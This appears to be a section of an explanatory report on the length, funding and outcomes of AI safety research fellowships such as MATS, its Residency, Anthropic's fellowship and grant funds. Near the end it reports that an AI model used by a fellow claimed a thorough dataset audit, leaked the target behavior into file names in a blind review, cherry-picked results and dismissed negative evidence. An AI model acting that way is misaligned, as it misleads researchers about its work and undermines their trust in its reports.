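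A fellow who wanted more time had to persuade a grantmaker to pay for it, and had to start well before week ten. MATS intended the research plan to serve partly as a draft grant proposal, and an LTFF grantmaker held a workshop on how the fund made decisions. Needing a grant presumably favored fellows who could promise a plausible result early. But MATS valued the requirement because it meant someone outside the program had judged the research worth funding.

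By 2026 MATS was paying for extensions itself. Its call for autumn 2026 applications says that over 80% of fellows continue for 6 to 12 months, on $7,680 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. In 2023 MATS accepted 25 of its 60 fellows for extensions, or 42%, so the share who continue has roughly doubled. The older acceptance rates understate this change because they are shares of applicants, not of the whole cohort.

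A fellow who expects to be in that 80% can choose a slower project and spend less of the main phase writing proposals. Even someone like Wentworth's Alice, with nothing to show in week ten, probably has a better chance of staying. But MATS and its mentors now judge their own fellows without a grantmaker's second opinion. Comparisons like the one between 59% and 75% publication rates will also be harder to learn from, since the few who leave will be an unusual group.

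The extension also differs from the main phase. In 2024 mentors usually met fellows less often during the extension, and research managers provided some of the missing support. Nearly half the fellows worked remotely, and some struggled with motivation. That arrangement suits someone who knows which experiments to run next better than someone who still needs help finding a question.

### Jobs after the 2024 extension

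About five months after that extension ended, MATS heard back from 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. One person joined such a lab in a technical job that wasn't about safety.

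Eighteen replies are too few for a reliable unemployment rate, and the fellows who didn't reply may have done better or worse. Still, four more months didn't guarantee a job. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure on its part to prepare fellows for what came next, and blamed weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill, among other things. In the survey at the end of the extension, most respondents worried about experience requirements. Top labs, for example, ask for three to five years of engineering experience, which neither a ten-week nor a six-month program can provide.

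Six of the 18 were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants, so the extension had only postponed their funding problem.

### The MATS Residency

In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, who will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on computing. In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS says it is offering the Residency because problems such as overseeing AI systems too complex for humans to check take "years, not weeks", which is close to the critics' argument.

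Applicants choose one of three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from other fields, and for MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. Anchor offers one to two years in a role similar to a staff researcher's. Incubation is for people founding a new research agenda or organization.

The Residency clearly provides time, and whether it changes incentives will depend on its reviews. In *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, MATS says it doesn't want "some arbitrary cadence of writing" to distract Anchor residents. But residents typically work in 12-week blocks, and at the end of each they submit a package of work to a panel of MATS staff and outside advisors. According to *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, the panel looks for "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress", and advisors may recommend whether to continue support.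 A resident will therefore have about as long to show results for each review as a fellow has in the main phase.

How much harm these checkpoints do depends on what the panel accepts as progress. If a careful explanation of why an approach failed counts, a resident can risk working on a hard problem. MATS says it wants residents to take risks, and it requires Incubation applicants to state in advance what would make them stop or change direction, which should make failure easier to admit. If the panel mostly rewards papers, residents will be paid much more than fellows but face the same pressure to produce legible output.

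The Residency does little for newcomers who drop out after an unsuccessful first project. MATS says Bridge isn't for people new to research. Anchor applicants don't need publications, but MATS asks them for evidence that they can take charge of an open-ended problem and make meaningful progress. A fellow who had spent ten weeks stuck on such a problem would need evidence from other work.

The MATS residency has no outcomes yet. MATS plans to make final offers for the first intake in late December 2026, and those residents will start in early 2027. Anyone who stays for two years will finish in 2029.

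### Grants after the Long-Term Future Fund

A grant can give a fellow time to do research outside a program. The LTFF has made over 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant was about $42,000, or five and a half months at the rate MATS now pays during extensions. That average includes grants to organizations as well as individuals, but it suggests that a typical grant paid for months of research rather than years. Short grants also put pressure on recipients to show visible progress.

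The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that AI safety had few other funders in 2017, but several now run large programs, including grants for career changes. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants this manager was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complex and took a disproportionate amount of time.

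About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders choose projects together. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, and individuals can apply. Another $0.9 million will go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds has already opened to replace the LTFF.

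The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. A grant at the top of that range could support someone for well over a year. EA Funds describes the money as "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to achieve little, and a researcher with a hard problem needs a funder with that attitude. But it thinks the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including fellowships, and too few ways to start organizations. A former fellow who wants a year to think alone can apply but isn't the applicant EA Funds most wants.

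The speed of grant decisions also matters because, as EA Funds notes, applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. The field could lose people with slow projects this way. EA Funds has made faster decisions a priority but hasn't set a target, and it warns of longer waits at first. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the charity evaluator hasn't yet assessed the new fund.

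### Lengths at other programs

Anthropic planned a six-month fellowship for its first cohort in 2025 and wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months, with a possible extension, and USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, advertises the same length for the January 2027 start. Four months is about 17 weeks, roughly the time a MATS fellow in 2024 needed to reach the NeurIPS deadline.

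Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. A later description on a University of Chicago page attributes the figure to just one earlier cohort. The extra few weeks may have helped a lot, but Anthropic's fellows also had mentors inside a frontier lab, about $15,000 a month for computing, and projects matched to the company's priorities.

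Anthropic's hiring figures contrast sharply with the MATS extension. Over 40% of its earlier fellows received a full-time offer, and Anthropic more recently said that over 35% had joined. Anthropic had watched these fellows work for months, and it looks for applicants who want a job there. Who sees a fellow's work may matter more for getting hired than how long the fellowship lasts.

PIBBSS, which mainly recruits researchers with at least a PhD from fields that study intelligent behavior, lengthened its summer fellowship to three months in 2024. It found the research more ready for publication than the year before and credited the fellows' greater seniority. The longer stay and a shared office in London could also have helped. PIBBSS had started an affiliate program for sustained research that January, but it still identified more structured support after the fellowship as an area for improvement.

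ERA, the successor to CERI in Cambridge, ran the shortest of these programs, which lasted eight weeks in 2023. Fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. ERA's organizers thought a lack of training in specific methods might explain the lower score, but doubted that better sessions could have done much for narrow projects in so short a time.

### What the extra months cost

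The table compares the direct costs for one person. The pay figures are totals for the whole period, calculated from the published rates.

| Support | Length | Pay | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS main phase, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $11,500 | $8,000 a month |
| MATS extension | 6 to 12 months | $46,080 to $92,160 | $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | about $66,700 | about $15,000 a month |
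| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $77,500 to $570,000 | no preset cap |

A twelve-month MATS extension costs up to about $188,000 in pay and computing, compared with $30,000 for a main phase. The same money could fund six more newcomers, or somewhat fewer after counting the housing, meals and travel that MATS covers.

Those newcomers would also need mentors, and in 2023 MATS considered mentors' time, more than money, its limiting constraint. Someone who meets a mentor for an hour a week uses ten hours of the mentor's time in a ten-week program. A year's extension would use 26 hours even if they met for an hour every two weeks. The Residency saves some of this time because advisors contribute mainly at reviews and don't supervise residents day to day. It is a sensible way to spend money when mentors are scarce, provided the residents can work alone.

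Short programs are also useful for screening potential researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. But some also proposed four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These views are compatible, because an employer can learn in a month whether someone is careful and quick, but needs much longer to see whether that person can choose a good problem and recover from setbacks.

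MATS believes that most of its impact will come from a small number of exceptional people, which supports trying many newcomers briefly and then investing heavily in a few. But MATS gives extensions to over 80% of fellows, so the initial ten weeks screen out few people. MATS may think it has screened enough at admission, or that even an average fellow gains more from six extra months than a new fellow would from ten weeks.

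The other argument for keeping programs short is that dangerous AI might arrive soon. In 2023 MATS wrote that it was trying to get as many people as was prudent working on AI safety in parallel, and that slower, more careful research in sequence would make more sense if there were more time. Someone who needs five years to mature can't help much if the critical decisions come in three. But parallel work helps only with problems that people can divide among themselves. If a central problem needs one person to think about it for two years, twelve people with two months each can't replace that person, and short timelines are a reason for that person to start now. MATS runs residencies alongside three short cohorts a year, which looks like a hedge between these views.

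### Whether AI agents make ten weeks longer

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, might let fellows do more in the same time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

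The gains are uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment, although they credited an agent with helping produce key ideas for one recent model.

The winter 2026 MATS fellow whose team spent five weeks exploring ran into the same weakness. The fellow used Claude heavily and found it bad at checking the quality of datasets it had generated, even though it would report a thorough audit. When asked to arrange a blind review, in which the reviewer shouldn't know what behavior a dataset contains, it often put the behavior in the file name. It also cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. Newer models may do better, but a beginner is poorly equipped to notice such mistakes. MATS's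 interviewees said that in engineering, too, senior people catch bad AI-written code, while junior people often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

Suppose a 17-week project consists of five weeks finding a question, ten weeks running experiments and two weeks writing. If AI agents sped up only the experiments, they would have to run them more than three times as fast for the project to fit into ten weeks. If the mentor supplies the question on the first day, the experiments need to go only 1.25 times as fast. Agents that are good at running experiments but poor at judging ideas would therefore help most with the narrow, ready-made projects that already suit a short program. They could also shorten the search for a question by letting a team test several ideas in a week, but someone would still have to decide which results to believe.

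More experiments also need more computing, and MATS has doubled the most it offers technical fellows for winter 2027, compared with autumn 2026.
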